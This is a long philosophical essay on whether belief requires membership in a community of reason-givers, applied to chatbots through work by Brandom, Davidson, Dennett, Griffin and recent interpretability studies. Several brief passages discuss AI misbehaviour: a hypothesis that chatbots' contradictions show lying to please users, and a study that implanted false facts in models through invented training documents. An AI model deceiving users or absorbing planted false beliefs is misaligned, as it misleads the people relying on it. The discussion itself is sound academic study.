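Blackburn also borrows a case from the philosopher Michael Dummett. A man who has lived alone on an island since birth finds a Rubik's cube on the beach and learns to solve it whenever he likes, perhaps with the help of diagrams he has drawn. He certainly seems to be following rules. Kripke suggests that when we describe him this way, we take him into our community and apply our own criteria to him. But we also apply our own criteria when we say that there is a tree on the island, and the tree's existence doesn't depend on us.

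The diary case looks convincing partly because the diarist never does anything with her entries. Blackburn supposes that she uses them to predict when the sensation will return, so that she can prepare for it or avoid it. Her predictions will sometimes fail, which gives her a reason to think that she misclassified a sensation, so she can no longer treat whatever seems right to her as right.

*Normativity and Community* defends the opposing view, that socially isolated individuals can't generate norms at all. A defender of this view could say that the diarist alone decides what a failed prediction shows. She might blame her classification, her memory or her theory of when the sensation comes, and nobody else can contest her decision. That is a real disadvantage, but a community whose predictions fail has the same choice, and nobody outside overrules it either. We also can't reasonably demand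 unlimited checking. *The Epistemology of Self knowledge and the Presuppositions of Rule following* argues that someone who was repeatedly wrong about her own intentions would hardly count as having intentions, and that a popular argument for the community view overlooks this.

Brandom has another reason for requiring other people, which doesn't depend on the sceptic. He thinks that claims are about things in the world only because people with different beliefs can restate one another's claims, as the visitor did when he worked out that the director could let him in. But a single person's beliefs also change. If a visitor once wrote in his diary, "The woman in the grey coat can let me in," and has since learned that she is the director, he can restate his own earlier belief in the same way. Human beings may well need other people to learn to do this, but that is a claim about how we acquire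 an ability, and Brandom needs a claim about what content is.

I think Blackburn is right about this step. Other people make correction faster and more reliable, but the argument from rules doesn't show that correctness is impossible without them.

### Assessors who cannot yet think

Brandom explains commitments by the attitudes of the people who attribute them, so his account can be criticized as circular. If treating someone as committed is already an intentional state, the account assumes the content it is meant to explain.

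Hattiangadi sets out Brandom's explanation in layers. On this explanation, someone has a commitment because others take her to have it. At the first layer, this means they are ready to punish her for certain things she does. Brandom imagines early human ancestors who can't yet talk and who show that an action is wrong by beating the offender with sticks. They need only the ability to respond differently to different things, so Brandom doesn't assume at this stage that they have thoughts.

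Hattiangadi objects that beating someone doesn't by itself determine what the beating is for. In her example, John points at something and says, "That's red." Emma is now disposed to punish him in some circumstances, and later she does. She might be holding him to a commitment to say that the thing is not blue, or to say that it is not grue. Her behaviour fits both, just as the woman's sums fitted both plus and quus. If Emma can think "He mustn't call it blue", that settles which commitment she is enforcing, but then she already has a thought with content. That thought would also need a standard of correctness, and the regress of rules would start again.

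One could answer that *we* supply the missing content when we interpret John and Emma as players in a game of commitments. Hattiangadi objects that this reverses Brandom's order of explanation, in which norms in practice come before anyone's explicit descriptions of them.

Salis answers her using the philosopher Joseph Heath's distinction between external and internal sanctions. A beating is an external sanction. An internal sanction changes what someone is entitled to do within the practice, as when a group bars an offender from its weekly festival. On this view, even a blow with a stick can be a move within the practice, because each party already has expectations about what the other will do and how he will respond. Only an outsider has to guess between "blue" and "grue", since someone inside the practice knows what the punishment was for. Brandom describes the resulting position as "norms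 all the way down".

The reply shows that Brandom doesn't have to reduce norms to dispositions to hit people. But Emma's expectation that John won't call the thing blue looks a lot like a thought about what he will say, and Salis doesn't explain how Emma could have it before she had any concepts. Heath himself, in *Brandom on the sources of normativity*, counts the chapter where Brandom sets out this part of his view among the most unsatisfactory in the book.

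Brandom can refuse to explain norms in other terms. He compares them with possibility and necessity, which philosophers use freely without having reduced them to anything simpler. Laurier responds that a notion can be irreducible and still need explaining, and that philosophers have made far more progress in explaining possibility than in explaining norms. The refusal also weakens the case against a solitary rule-follower, which was that nothing about her, described without norms, made one answer correct. If Brandom may treat a community's norms as basic, a defender of the solitary rule-follower can ask to treat hers as basic too.

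### Who makes the rules

Gideon Rosen's paper *Who Makes the Rules Around Here?* (1997) questions whether attitudes could create norms. As Hattiangadi summarises it, Rosen sees no sensible way that first taking something to be correct could make it correct. Pieces of paper are money because people treat them as money, but people do this by having beliefs and intentions about the paper, so the example relies on states whose contents Brandom is trying to explain.

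Even if attitudes can create norms, it isn't clear whose attitudes count. If everyone in a community infers from "It's a whale" to "It's a fish", the inference seems to be correct by their norms, and nobody there can be wrong to draw it. McDowell (1984) objects to a similar consequence in Crispin Wright's reading of Wittgenstein and calls it a kind of idealism, because it leaves no room for how things are apart from what the community would accept. But if only *correct* attitudes count, we need to know what makes them correct.

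Brandom denies that the community as a whole settles what is correct. In *Making It Explicit* he describes only particular scorekeepers, each of whom distinguishes what is correct from what people take to be correct, and none of whom judges from outside every point of view. Ana can apply this distinction to Ben, to herself last week, or to everyone she knows. When we say that the people who called whales fish were wrong, we rely on our own view of what follows from "whale", and someone may later say that we were wrong too.

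This explains why no speaker has to equate "correct" with "generally accepted", but its only account of what makes a whole community mistaken is that some scorekeeper would say so. Wu (2022), in *Robert Brandom on Semantics and the Objectivity of Conceptual Norms*, concludes that Brandom secures a weak kind of objectivity, but only by contradicting his claim that attitudes create norms. Brandom could answer that asking for more means asking for a verdict from nobody's point of view. Someone who thinks that whales were mammals before there were any scorekeepers will still want to know why the meaning of "whale" can't depend on the animals as well as on the people who use the word.

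### Whether norms of inference determine meaning

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore object to the account on different grounds in *Brandom's Burdens* (2001). They argue that even if communities create norms for inference, those norms can't give sentences their meaning, because meaning is compositional. People understand sentences they have never heard by combining the meanings of the words, and inferential roles don't combine in that way.

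For example, someone might infer that a place is crowded because it is a free museum. She wouldn't infer this just because it is free, since the park is free and usually empty, or just because it is a museum, since most museums are quiet. So although she understood "free museum" the first time she heard it, the phrase's role in her reasoning includes an inference that she couldn't have worked out from the roles of "free" and "museum" separately.

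Fodor and Lepore could allow that some inferences belong to a word's meaning and others reflect what people believe about the world. But then Brandom would have to say which are which, and philosophers have struggled to draw that distinction since W. V. Quine attacked it in the 1950s.

Brandom replies in *Between Saying and Doing* (2008) that learning a language doesn't require meaning to be compositional in the strict sense. Speakers only need to be able to work out the meanings of complex sentences from the meanings of simpler ones, which may include many sentences that aren't parts of the complex one. He uses incompatibility to show how this works for sentences built with logical words such as "not" and "and". This is a good answer for those sentences, but it doesn't cover "free museum", which contains no logical words.

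Fodor's own view is much further from Brandom's. MacFarlane reports that Fodor holds that a creature could in principle have just one concept, which would then have no role in inference. On such a view, a concept gets its content from its causal or lawlike connections with things in the world, whether or not anybody assesses its use.

### Davidson's route through error

The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) also argued that thought requires other people, but he started from the concept of belief rather than from rules. In *Thought and Talk* (1975) he claims that a person can't have a belief without understanding that it might be mistaken. This requires the concept of belief, and with it the idea of a truth that doesn't depend on what she thinks. Davidson holds that she can get that idea only by interpreting what someone else says.

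*Rational Animals* (1982) illustrates the first part with a coin. Someone believes she has a coin in her pocket, empties the pocket and finds nothing. To be surprised, in Davidson's sense, she must recognise that her earlier belief was false, and a change in her behaviour is not enough.

For the second part, Davidson uses a comparison with surveying. A person fixed to one spot can't work out how far away an object is, but if she can move, she can take a bearing from each end of a baseline and find where the two lines meet. He thinks two speakers who respond to the same object, and to each other, are in a similar position. Communication is their baseline, and it gives each of them the idea of an object that exists independently of their responses. He calls this triangulation.

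In later papers, Davidson used triangulation to explain what thoughts are about. A child who says "table" when she sees a table is responding to the table, but also to the light that reaches her eyes and to activity in her nerves, and her word could refer to any of these. Her teacher also responds to the table, but not to the child's nerves. The table is where the two chains of causes meet, so it is what the child is talking about.

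Both parts of the argument have gaps. A creature might make mistakes without understanding that it can, and Davidson needs a reason to say that such a creature has no beliefs. He also admits in *Rational Animals* that he can't prove communication is the only source of the idea of objective truth, though he can't think of another. Blackburn's diarist suggests one, because she could learn from a failed prediction that something seemed right but wasn't. Davidson might reply that she must already have had the idea of truth to understand the failure, but he would then face the same question about how a child understands her teacher's correction.

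MacFarlane points out that Davidson and Brandom both think there is nothing more to meaning than what we need to make sense of how people use language. But Davidson builds his theory around truth, while Brandom builds his around inference and scorekeeping. For Davidson, an interpreter works out under what conditions a speaker's sentences are true, together with what she believes and wants, so that her behaviour makes sense as a whole. MacFarlane argues that explaining meaning by use gives no reason to prefer Brandom's approach.

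Davidson and Brandom also differ in what they require of other people. Davidson requires a second speaker who can interpret the first, but he denied that the two must share a set of linguistic rules. Brandom requires participants to hold one another responsible for what they say, which Davidson's triangulation does not. Brandom's participants need no concept of belief at the start, because they can treat one another as committed before they have a word for what they are doing.

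### From content to the believer

If all the premises of Brandom's argument are true, then content depends on a practice of mutual assessment (the content thesis). If attributing a belief is also a way of keeping score, as he says, then whoever attributes one must be able to take part in such a practice (the attributor thesis). But it doesn't follow that whatever *has* a belief must belong to a community with such a practice.

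A banknote has value only because people buy and sell things, though it doesn't buy or sell anything itself. Similarly, the contents of beliefs could exist because of a community, whose members could then correctly use them to describe things outside it, including a chatbot. Brandom recognises such attributions. In a passage quoted in *Games and Workshops*, he says that the intentionality of creatures without language derives from that of their interpreters, "who as a community exhibit a nonderivative, original intentionality". He credits original intentionality to the community here, so he needs a further reason to credit it to individual members and withhold it from everything else.

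The extra premise would have to be that a belief is more like a debt than like the value of a banknote. Both depend on a social practice, but a debt must belong to someone who has to answer for it. In Brandom's terms, a system believes that the museum is open only if it has itself undertaken a commitment to that claim, which requires being able to respond to challenges and hold others to their claims.

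This premise says that a believer must be answerable for what it believes and must also hold others answerable. The comparison with debt supports only the first part, since a person can owe money without ever having lent any or demanded repayment from anyone. The second part needs another argument. Brandom's best one is that no one could understand what she is committed to without being able to tell when a claim conflicts with it, and that she would use this same ability to assess other people's claims. But someone could have this ability without taking part in a practice of assessing others.

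Davidson's argument is directly about what a believer must be like. If he is right, a system that can't interpret others and has no concept of error has no beliefs, whatever contents the people around it can supply. His conclusion depends on the claim that a believer must have the concept of belief. Many people who credit dogs and small children with beliefs will reject that claim.

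## Attributing beliefs without requiring membership

Dogs and small children are the usual counterexamples to the community requirement. A dog watches a ball roll under the sofa, then scratches at the sofa until someone moves it. Its owner says the dog believes the ball is under there, though the dog doesn't exchange reasons with anyone. If this is literally true, belief doesn't require membership in a community of reason-givers, or the understanding of error that Davidson requires.

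### Apes, toddlers and hidden food

Josep Call's *Inferences about the Location of Food in the Great Apes* (2004) describes a better test than an anecdote about a dog, which may just be going where it last saw the ball. Call tested twelve chimpanzees, eight gorillas, six orangutans and four bonobos. An experimenter put food in one of two cups, then let the ape look into a cup or shook it so that any food inside would rattle. In the most important trials, the experimenter showed or shook only the empty cup. As a group, the apes still chose the other cup more often than they would have by chance. Control tests counted against simpler explanations, such as a liking for noisy cups.

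Later experiments with apes and monkeys have repeated the result more reliably for sight than for sound. Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey, in *The Emergence of Reasoning by the Disjunctive Syllogism in Early Childhood* (2016), pointed out that an animal could pass by avoiding a cup it knows to be empty, without concluding that the food must be in the other. They gave children two pairs of cups, hid a sticker in each pair and showed that one cup was empty. The other cup in that pair must then hold a sticker, while each cup in the second pair has only an even chance. Children aged three to five favoured the certain cup, but children of two and a half did not, even though 23-month-olds passed the version with two cups.

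So Call's result doesn't prove that apes reason by elimination. But even on the simpler explanation, the ape has a state that tracks where the food isn't, changes with what the ape sees, and combines with hunger to determine where the ape reaches. The state would be mistaken if the experimenter had secretly moved the food. Having such a state is most of what people mean when they say that an animal believes something, and the apes had it without having to defend their choices.

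Brandom has two replies to such cases. The first is that the animal's intentionality derives from that of its interpreters. This is hard to accept, because the ape reaches for the right cup whether or not anyone is interpreting it. The second, in *Between Saying and Doing*, is that animals have a lesser kind of intentionality of their own. He calls this "practical intentionality", the ability to deal skilfully with objects and adjust to the results, and distinguishes it from the "discursive intentionality" of creatures that use concepts.

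In *Brandom and the brutes*, Nicholas Griffin (2018) calls the phrase "discursive intentionality" a Trojan horse. It seems to mean the intentionality of those who can discuss their beliefs and desires, but Brandom uses it for the intentionality of everyone who has beliefs and desires. The two groups may turn out to be the same, but Brandom has to show that they are.

Griffin agrees with Brandom that states get their content from their role in inference. His main objection is that propositional content doesn't require practices of giving and asking for reasons. When Brandom introduces these practices, he claims only that they suffice for such content, which Griffin accepts. But an ape's state could get its content from the inferences the ape actually makes, such as the one from "not in this cup" to "try that one". According to Griffin, Brandom sometimes acknowledges the gap between sufficient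 and necessary but does nothing to close it. Griffin also accuses him of treating what someone needs in order to *ascribe* a state as what a creature needs in order to be *in* it.

A defender of Brandom can ask exactly what the dog believes. The dog doesn't know the rules of tennis, so perhaps it has no concept of a ball. Griffin answers a similar worry about bones by saying that there are many concepts of a bone, and that a specific belief need not be precise. Someone can believe that many people came to a meeting without having a number in mind. Griffin grants that many beliefs about rabbits are beyond a dog because it has no language, but he doubts that it needs logical vocabulary to have a belief about where the rabbit is.

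Griffin suggests that some animals also keep score. He describes a study in which James Gould trained honeybees to collect food from a platform in the middle of a lake. When they danced to advertise it, no other bees followed, but many did once the platform was on the far shore. On the most obvious reading, the bees in the hive understood what the dancers were "claiming" and didn't believe it. Griffin says his case doesn't depend on this reading. Margaret Wray and colleagues repeated the test in *Honeybees Do Not Reject Dances for "Implausible" Locations* (2008) and found that bees did not reject the dances for food on a lake.

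The apes are better evidence, because they make the community requirement hard to defend as a claim about every belief. But they give little reason to think that chatbots have beliefs, since apes perceive, move and look after themselves without speaking, while chatbots produce a lot of language, often without perceiving or moving anything. To judge whether a chatbot has beliefs, we need to know what makes an ape's states beliefs and whether a chatbot's states might have the same features.

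### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) held that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as rational. He called this the intentional stance. We work out what the system ought to believe, given its situation and what it has had a chance to learn, and what it ought to want, given its purposes. We then predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true. Someone who knows nothing about a chess program's code can use this method to predict that it will take an undefended queen.

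Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, notes that Dennett took pains to deny that this makes beliefs convenient fictions. The stance succeeds because it picks out "real patterns" in the world. Someone who knew every number in the museum chatbot's network might be able to predict each word it produced and still miss that five of its wrong answers came from one mistake about the date.

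Dennett's view belongs to a wider family called interpretationism. In a recent formulation by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Davidson also tied belief to interpretation, but he required believers to be able to interpret others, which this formulation does not.

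If interpretationism is true, experiments on behaviour can settle whether language models have beliefs. Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder ran one for *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They used 500 cases in each of three areas. A model had to judge whether a patient needed a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, or which of two groups in a survey experiment had the higher average. For every case they asked for 16 separate outputs, such as a probability, a yes-or-no decision or a response to a bet at stated odds. They then looked for a single number, *z*, that would account for all 16. They interpreted *z*, which lies between 0 and 1, as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no action their rule was:

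logit Pr(action) = α + β × logit(*z*), where logit(*p*) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The constants α and β depend on the question. Together they set the degree of belief at which the model acts half the time, and β sets how sharply its behaviour changes around that point. Suppose a chatbot recommends a trip to the museum half the time when its degree of belief that the museum is open is 0.8. If β is 5, it recommends the trip about 98% of the time at a belief of 0.9 and less than 1% of the time at 0.6. If β is 0.5, it does so about 60% and 38% of the time, so knowing what it believes barely helps to predict what it will recommend.

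Smolin and Wilder inferred *z*, a single degree of belief for each case, from some of a model's outputs and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the outputs. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number for each case brought no detectable improvement.

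An interpretationist should conclude that the best models have beliefs about patients and werewolves. But the test is narrow, because each question has only two possible answers and all 16 outputs concern the same case with the same information. A model could do well on it and still fail to maintain its belief later in a conversation.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think such instability may be the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs and desires, since a small change of wording can produce very different behaviour. They suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that the varied outputs might all serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. In the second case, a chatbot's contradictory statements would be evidence that it lies, not that it lacks beliefs. They are also impressed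 by coding agents, which split a task into parts, test their work and revise a failing plan. But users set these agents' goals, and many of the agents start each session with no memory of the last. Goldstein and Levinstein call the behavioural evidence inconclusive.

An older objection to interpretationism is that behaviour alone could never be enough for having beliefs. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous stored list. We could predict its replies very well by taking the intentional stance, yet few people would say that it believes anything. The objection suggests that we should look inside language models, though it doesn't show that they are like Block's machine.

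### Looking for beliefs inside the network

Representationalists hold that a system believes the museum is open only if it has an internal state that represents the museum as open and has the right effects on its reasoning and behaviour. Fodor and the American philosopher Fred Dretske both defended versions of this view.

Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. To represent something, an internal state must carry information about the world, affect what the system does, and do so in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. Its structure must also mirror the structure of what it represents, and a selection process, such as evolution or training, must have given it its role. They argue that language models meet all five conditions.

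One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. They then trained a probe, a separate program that predicts some fact from the network's internal activity, to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. It was wrong only 1.7% of the time. The probe might have computed the board itself from traces of the moves, so Li and colleagues also edited the activity to represent a different board. The model's next moves changed to fit the edited position.

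Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have internal representations, but they don't conclude that these are beliefs. A belief also has to guide action, and they leave open whether language models have stable enough dispositions to act. Still, they think the question is easier for representationalists than for interpretationists, since researchers can inspect every part of a network.

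They also answer an argument based on the work of Grace Helton, who holds that a system has a belief only if it can change that belief in response to strong counter-evidence. A chatbot may seem to fail this condition because its weights stay fixed after training. They reply that its internal activity still changes with the conversation. Once the user mentions the public holiday, the chatbot may, for the rest of the conversation, represent the museum as closed.

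Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a research programme for finding such states. He wants to explain AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions, as people explain one another, and sets the challenge of "thought logging", building systems that record all of an AI system's relevant attitudes over time. A log of the museum chatbot might show a high degree of belief that the museum was open, then a sharp drop at the words "public holiday". If the drop came only after the chatbot had written its apology, we would have reason to doubt that a change of mind led it to withdraw the claim.

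### An experiment on belief states

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested something close to an entry in such a log. They used simple processes that print letters while switching among settings that an observer can't see. An ideal observer would assign each setting a probability and update it after every letter. Balcells and colleagues call this set of probabilities the "belief state". Suppose two settings are equally likely at first, and one prints F 90% of the time and the other 20%. After a single F, the probability of the first setting is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. The observer then adjusts this for the chance that the process has switched settings.

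They gave six openly available language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 such processes, 30 of which they had designed. The models received no description of how the letters were generated. The researchers trained probes on 1,000 positions from the last part of each sequence to read the ideal observer's probabilities from each model's internal activity, then tested the probes on another 4,000 positions. At the best layer of each model, the probes accounted for between 83% and 99% of the variation in those probabilities. Probes trained on shuffled or random probabilities did very badly.

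Balcells and colleagues also altered the part of the activity that the probes had identified. When the altered activity matched the correct belief state, the models predicted the next letter about as well as before, but when it matched an unrelated one, their predictions became much worse. So this activity affects what the models write, as a representationalist would require.

The result is limited because the researchers chose processes that the models could already predict well, and some effects were weak or absent in the smallest model. They also found signs that the models used their internal information imperfectly when producing outputs. More importantly, "belief state" is a technical term here. A satnav may also keep probabilities for where the car is and update them with each signal, without believing anything in the way its driver does.

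Friedman and Duede describe four conditions, taken from Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, that would bring an internal state closer to belief. Such states should mostly be true where we would expect the system to be right, be consistent with one another, work the same way across subjects, and guide what the system does. Researchers have looked for them by training probes to separate true statements from false ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that these probes can do no better than chance when judging a statement requires counting over a list of more than two items, and that adding instructions to the prompt changes what the probes learn. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that its probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

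Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think a probe that separates true statements from false ones might be picking up "widely believed by experts", because the two labels agree on nearly every example. The probe also can't easily distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for the purpose at hand. To finish her timetable, a tour guide may accept that the museum will be open without believing it. Acceptance varies with the stakes, while belief responds to evidence and should stay the same when only the stakes change. To tell which state a chatbot is in, someone would have to vary the stakes and the evidence separately, for example by asking about the museum on behalf of one tourist, then on behalf of a school that must pay for three coaches, before changing the evidence.

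For this reason, Friedman and Duede want researchers to study behaviour in many settings before looking for mechanisms. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience. Nobody would discover that birds fly by studying a single ostrich feather, but someone who has watched birds fly knows what to ask about feathers.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) gives their worry some support. The study implanted false facts in language models by training them on invented documents. The documents' apparent credibility had little effect on how well a model learned a fact. Whether they were consistent and stated the fact directly mattered more. A person who read that a museum had closed for good would normally care whether the museum or a stranger had written it. The finding concerns training, so it doesn't show that models ignore credibility in conversation. But a probe could detect a stable "belief" of this sort without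 revealing how little its formation had depended on good evidence.

The criticism is fair as a demand for more evidence, but it doesn't show that behaviour comes first in every case. We can't tell from behaviour alone whether a chatbot drew on a stored picture of the board or a list of memorised games, so Li and colleagues had to look inside the network.

### Starting with the chatbot's answers

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think both camps make the matter harder than it is. We find out what people believe without consulting a theory of belief or scanning their brains, and Cappelen and Dever recommend the same approach for chatbots. Someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, and it answers that it is Paris. Their step from such an answer to beliefs and intentions goes through a series of connections:

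- Anything that reliably and correctly answers questions on a topic knows things about it.
- Anything that knows something also believes it.
- Anything that answers a question performs an action, and anything that acts has intentions and goals.

They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent.

The argument resembles functionalism, the view that having a mental state is having a state with the right causes and effects. Cappelen and Dever reject the comparison because they treat answers as *evidence* of belief, not as what belief consists in. Evidence can support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we reasonably conclude that he is the murderer, though he could be innocent. Their argument therefore survives Block's example of a machine that gives sensible answers by looking them up in a vast table, without understanding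 them. A sceptic has to identify a feature, show that nothing can have beliefs without it, and show that chatbots lack it.

*Going Whole Hog* is right that a bare possibility is no objection. But how strongly an answer supports belief depends on how the system came to produce it. Correct answers from a student are good evidence of knowledge because students usually can't produce many of them without it. Developers train chatbots to write what a knowledgeable person would write, so the same answers from a chatbot may be weaker evidence. Brandom's followers also offer more than a bare possibility, since they specify that a believer must be answerable for what it claims. The argument in *Going Whole Hog* therefore doesn't answer the community requirement.

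### Belief by degrees

Shevlin proposes that language models may be "minimal cognitive agents", with limited belief-like and desire-like states and perhaps little other mental life. He replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system has beliefs and desires with several scales. States can vary in how responsive they are to evidence, how widely they can be used in drawing conclusions, and how closely they are tied to feeling.

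Human beliefs already vary on these scales. A religious conviction may be deeply felt and slow to change, while a belief about where someone left her glasses is neither. People with Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they often don't reconcile this with their other beliefs. Some philosophers place the delusion halfway between belief and imagination.

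Shevlin compares belief with eyesight. Vertebrate eyes and many insect eyes detect light with different kinds of cell that respond in opposite ways, but biologists can still study vision in both. Similarly, a theory of human belief might include features that no language model has, while a broader theory covers both humans and language models. The risk is that the broader theory will also attribute beliefs to a chess computer. Shevlin replies that a chess computer's states concern only chess, while a language model has belief-like states about almost anything people discuss and can combine them to reach new conclusions.

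We could place a system on most of these scales by measuring how it revises its claims and applies them to new subjects. A chatbot that withdrew its claim about the museum because of the holiday would score higher for responding to evidence than one that gives way to any remark. But Shevlin deliberately sets aside whether a language model's states have content in any demanding sense, which is the subject of Brandom's argument. A supporter of Brandom could accept every score and still deny that the chatbot's states are about the museum. She could also propose answerability as another scale, so that membership would make a system more of a believer but wouldn't be required for it to have beliefs.

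### Two concepts of belief

One could try to end the dispute by saying that "belief" stands for two concepts. In the first, used for prediction, a system has a belief if we can predict what it will do from a state or pattern in it. In the second, used for accountability, a system has a belief if it has committed itself to a claim and is obliged to give a reason for it. Dennett and the representationalists would then be describing the first concept, and Brandom the second.

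Ordinary cases support the distinction. A manager may argue at length that her older staff learn as quickly as the younger ones, yet never choose them for training. We should say that she doesn't believe this if we want to predict whom she will choose, but that she is committed to it if we want to hold her to what she said. The ape has a belief only in the predictive sense. Language models can show a similar split. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compares models' stated estimates with the way they continue a text. In smaller models, telling the model a rate affected only the stated estimate, while showing it a record affected only the continuation. In larger models, the stated estimates and continuations were closer together.

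The distinction removes part of the dispute. If someone says the museum chatbot believed the museum was open, and means that this belief explains its advice, they don't contradict someone who says the chatbot was never answerable for the claim.

But the proposal does not settle other disagreements. It assumes that a predictive state can be *about* the museum without any practice of giving reasons, which Brandom denies in his argument about content. Griffin's objection and the weakness of the case against a solitary rule-follower are good reasons to reject Brandom's view, but the claim that there are two concepts is not.

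The two concepts are also hard to separate in human life. Friedman and Duede discuss "mindshaping", the view that people attribute beliefs partly in order to regulate one another. If a woman's friends think she believes eating meat is wrong, she knows what they will think if she orders a steak, and this makes her easier to predict. If this view is right, attributing beliefs to people helps predict their behavior partly because people hold one another accountable. It may not work as well for a system that doesn't respond to such pressure, though the results with capable models suggest that it can still work well.

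Some words, such as "lie", depend on both concepts. The belief behind a lie could be predictive, since it explains the choice of words, but a lie is also an assertion, and an assertion is a commitment. So if the museum chatbot has predictive beliefs but can't undertake commitments, it might deceive a user without, strictly speaking, lying to him.

The proposal mostly shifts the dispute to more useful questions. Someone judging a particular claim about a system can ask whether she wants to predict the system or hold it accountable, and look for the matching evidence. The community requirement is implausible for predictive belief, as the evidence from apes suggests. For accountable belief, something like the requirement is close to true by definition, and the open question is whether a machine could meet it.

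| Account | What it requires for belief | Verdict on the museum chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Brandom's community requirement | The system holds others to their commitments, and they hold it to its own | It had no belief unless it is a member |
| Griffin's version of inferentialism | The state plays a suitable part in the system's own inferences, with or without language | Possibly a belief, if it really drew conclusions from the claim |
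| Dennett's intentional stance | Treating the system as rational reveals a real pattern in its behaviour | It believed the museum was open, so far as this predicts what else it wrote |
| Interpretationism, as Goldstein and Lederman state it | The hypothesis that it is rational and has this belief predicts its actions well enough | Probably a belief if its advice fits the claim; probably not if any remark would have changed it |
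| Representationalism | An internal state represents the museum as open and guides reasoning and action | Undecided until someone examines the network and its behaviour |
| Cappelen and Dever | No fixed condition; answering questions is strong evidence of belief | It believed the museum was open, unless a sceptic shows that it lacks something believers need |
| Shevlin's minimal cognitive agents | Enough of several features that come in degrees | A belief to some degree, and more of one if it withdrew the claim because of the holiday |
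| Two concepts | For prediction, a state or pattern that explains behaviour; for accountability, a commitment | Plausibly a predictive belief; an accountable one only if it can undertake commitments |

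## What a machine would need in order to be a member

Brandom thinks that a machine could in principle hold commitments of its own. He told Frápolli and Wischin that what matters is whether a creature's activities have the right structure, not whether it has an on/off switch. He described the boundary of discursive practice as "a sharp, bright line". He admitted that this fits poorly with his pragmatism, which usually leads him to look for intermediate cases. On this question he follows the rationalist part of his philosophy, which requires definite answers about what follows from what.

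A sharp line makes sense for practices but less so for individuals. The participants in a practice either keep separate track of commitments and entitlements or they don't. But a child takes years to learn to give and ask for reasons, and nobody could name the day she became a member. A machine might also meet some of Brandom's conditions long before it meets the others, so it helps to consider them one at a time.

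### The checklist

A member must be able to make assertions. Brandom considers this necessary and sufficient for a discursive practice, and thinks that all other uses of language build on it. Near the start of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein describes a builder who calls out "Slab!" and an assistant who brings one. Brandom calls this a vocal game but not a verbal one, because the call is only a signal with a proper response. An order to shut the door also specifies what would count as obeying it, so only someone who can say that the door is shut can give such an order. A door that responds to spoken commands is therefore no closer to membership than an ordinary door, however many commands it responds to.

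In *Reasoning and Representing*, Brandom (2025) includes both assertion and denial in his minimal model of a discursive practice, which express the attitudes of accepting and rejecting. A chatbot that accepted whatever anyone told it would not meet even this minimum.

Asserting a sentence also differs from producing it. In his essay on Kant, Brandom separates the act of endorsing a claim from its content. Someone who says "If the museum is open, we should go" uses the words "the museum is open" without endorsing them. A language model produces those words by the same process whether it is giving advice or writing a museum guard's line in a story. To count as asserting them only when it gives advice, the model would have to treat the two cases differently afterwards. For example, it might withdraw the advice when a user shows that it is wrong, but leave the guard's line unchanged.

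Making assertions requires several further abilities. Brandom listed the first four below in the interview, and the fifth comes from his account of how someone undertakes a commitment:

- **Separating commitment from entitlement.** The machine must be able to treat a user as bound by a claim that she has no good reason for.
- **Passing both along by inference.** If she says that the museum closes on public holidays and that today is one, the machine must hold her to the conclusion that it is closed. It must also stop counting her as entitled to that conclusion on those grounds if one of her premises loses its support.
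- **Passing both along by testimony.** If she repeats what a guard told her, she takes on his claim together with whatever entitlement he had. She loses that entitlement if he was joking.
- **Attributing commitments and entitlements to others.** The machine must keep such a record for the people it talks to, and act on it.
- **Acknowledging its own commitments.** It must treat some claims as ones that it has to defend or give up.

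The machine must be able to do these things in practice, but it doesn't have to describe them. Frápolli suggested to Brandom that computers might already recognise authority, since they let a programmer with the right password change the system. This falls well short of Brandom's standards, because a password check sorts commands into permitted and forbidden, and he says a practice with only one such distinction is not yet discursive. Brandom says that Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who studies primates, agreed with him that chimpanzees fall short too.

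### Knowing what to ignore

Brandom expected defeasible reasoning to be the hardest part for a machine. The museum chatbot, for example, has to ignore floods and burst pipes until someone mentions one. He connected this with the frame problem in computer science, roughly the problem of how a program can work out what a change affects without checking everything it has stored. In 2018 he thought nobody had a good formal representation of such reasoning, and that it remained to be seen whether neural networks were suited to it. His later book with Hlobil gives a formal treatment. But people reasoned defeasibly for a very long time without one, so a machine might too.

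He had been more pessimistic ten years earlier. *Between Saying and Doing* contains an argument against what he calls pragmatic AI functionalism. As *A Defence of AI Functionalism Against Brandom's Arguments from Holism* explains, this is the claim that we can analyse the ability to use language as an arrangement of simpler abilities, none of them linguistic. Long division works like this, because anyone who can multiply and subtract can do it by taking those steps in the right order. Brandom argues that talking is unlikely to work the same way:

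1. A speaker has to revise her beliefs when she learns something, and any new belief could bear on any old one.
2. She can't check them all, so she must be able to ignore most of them.
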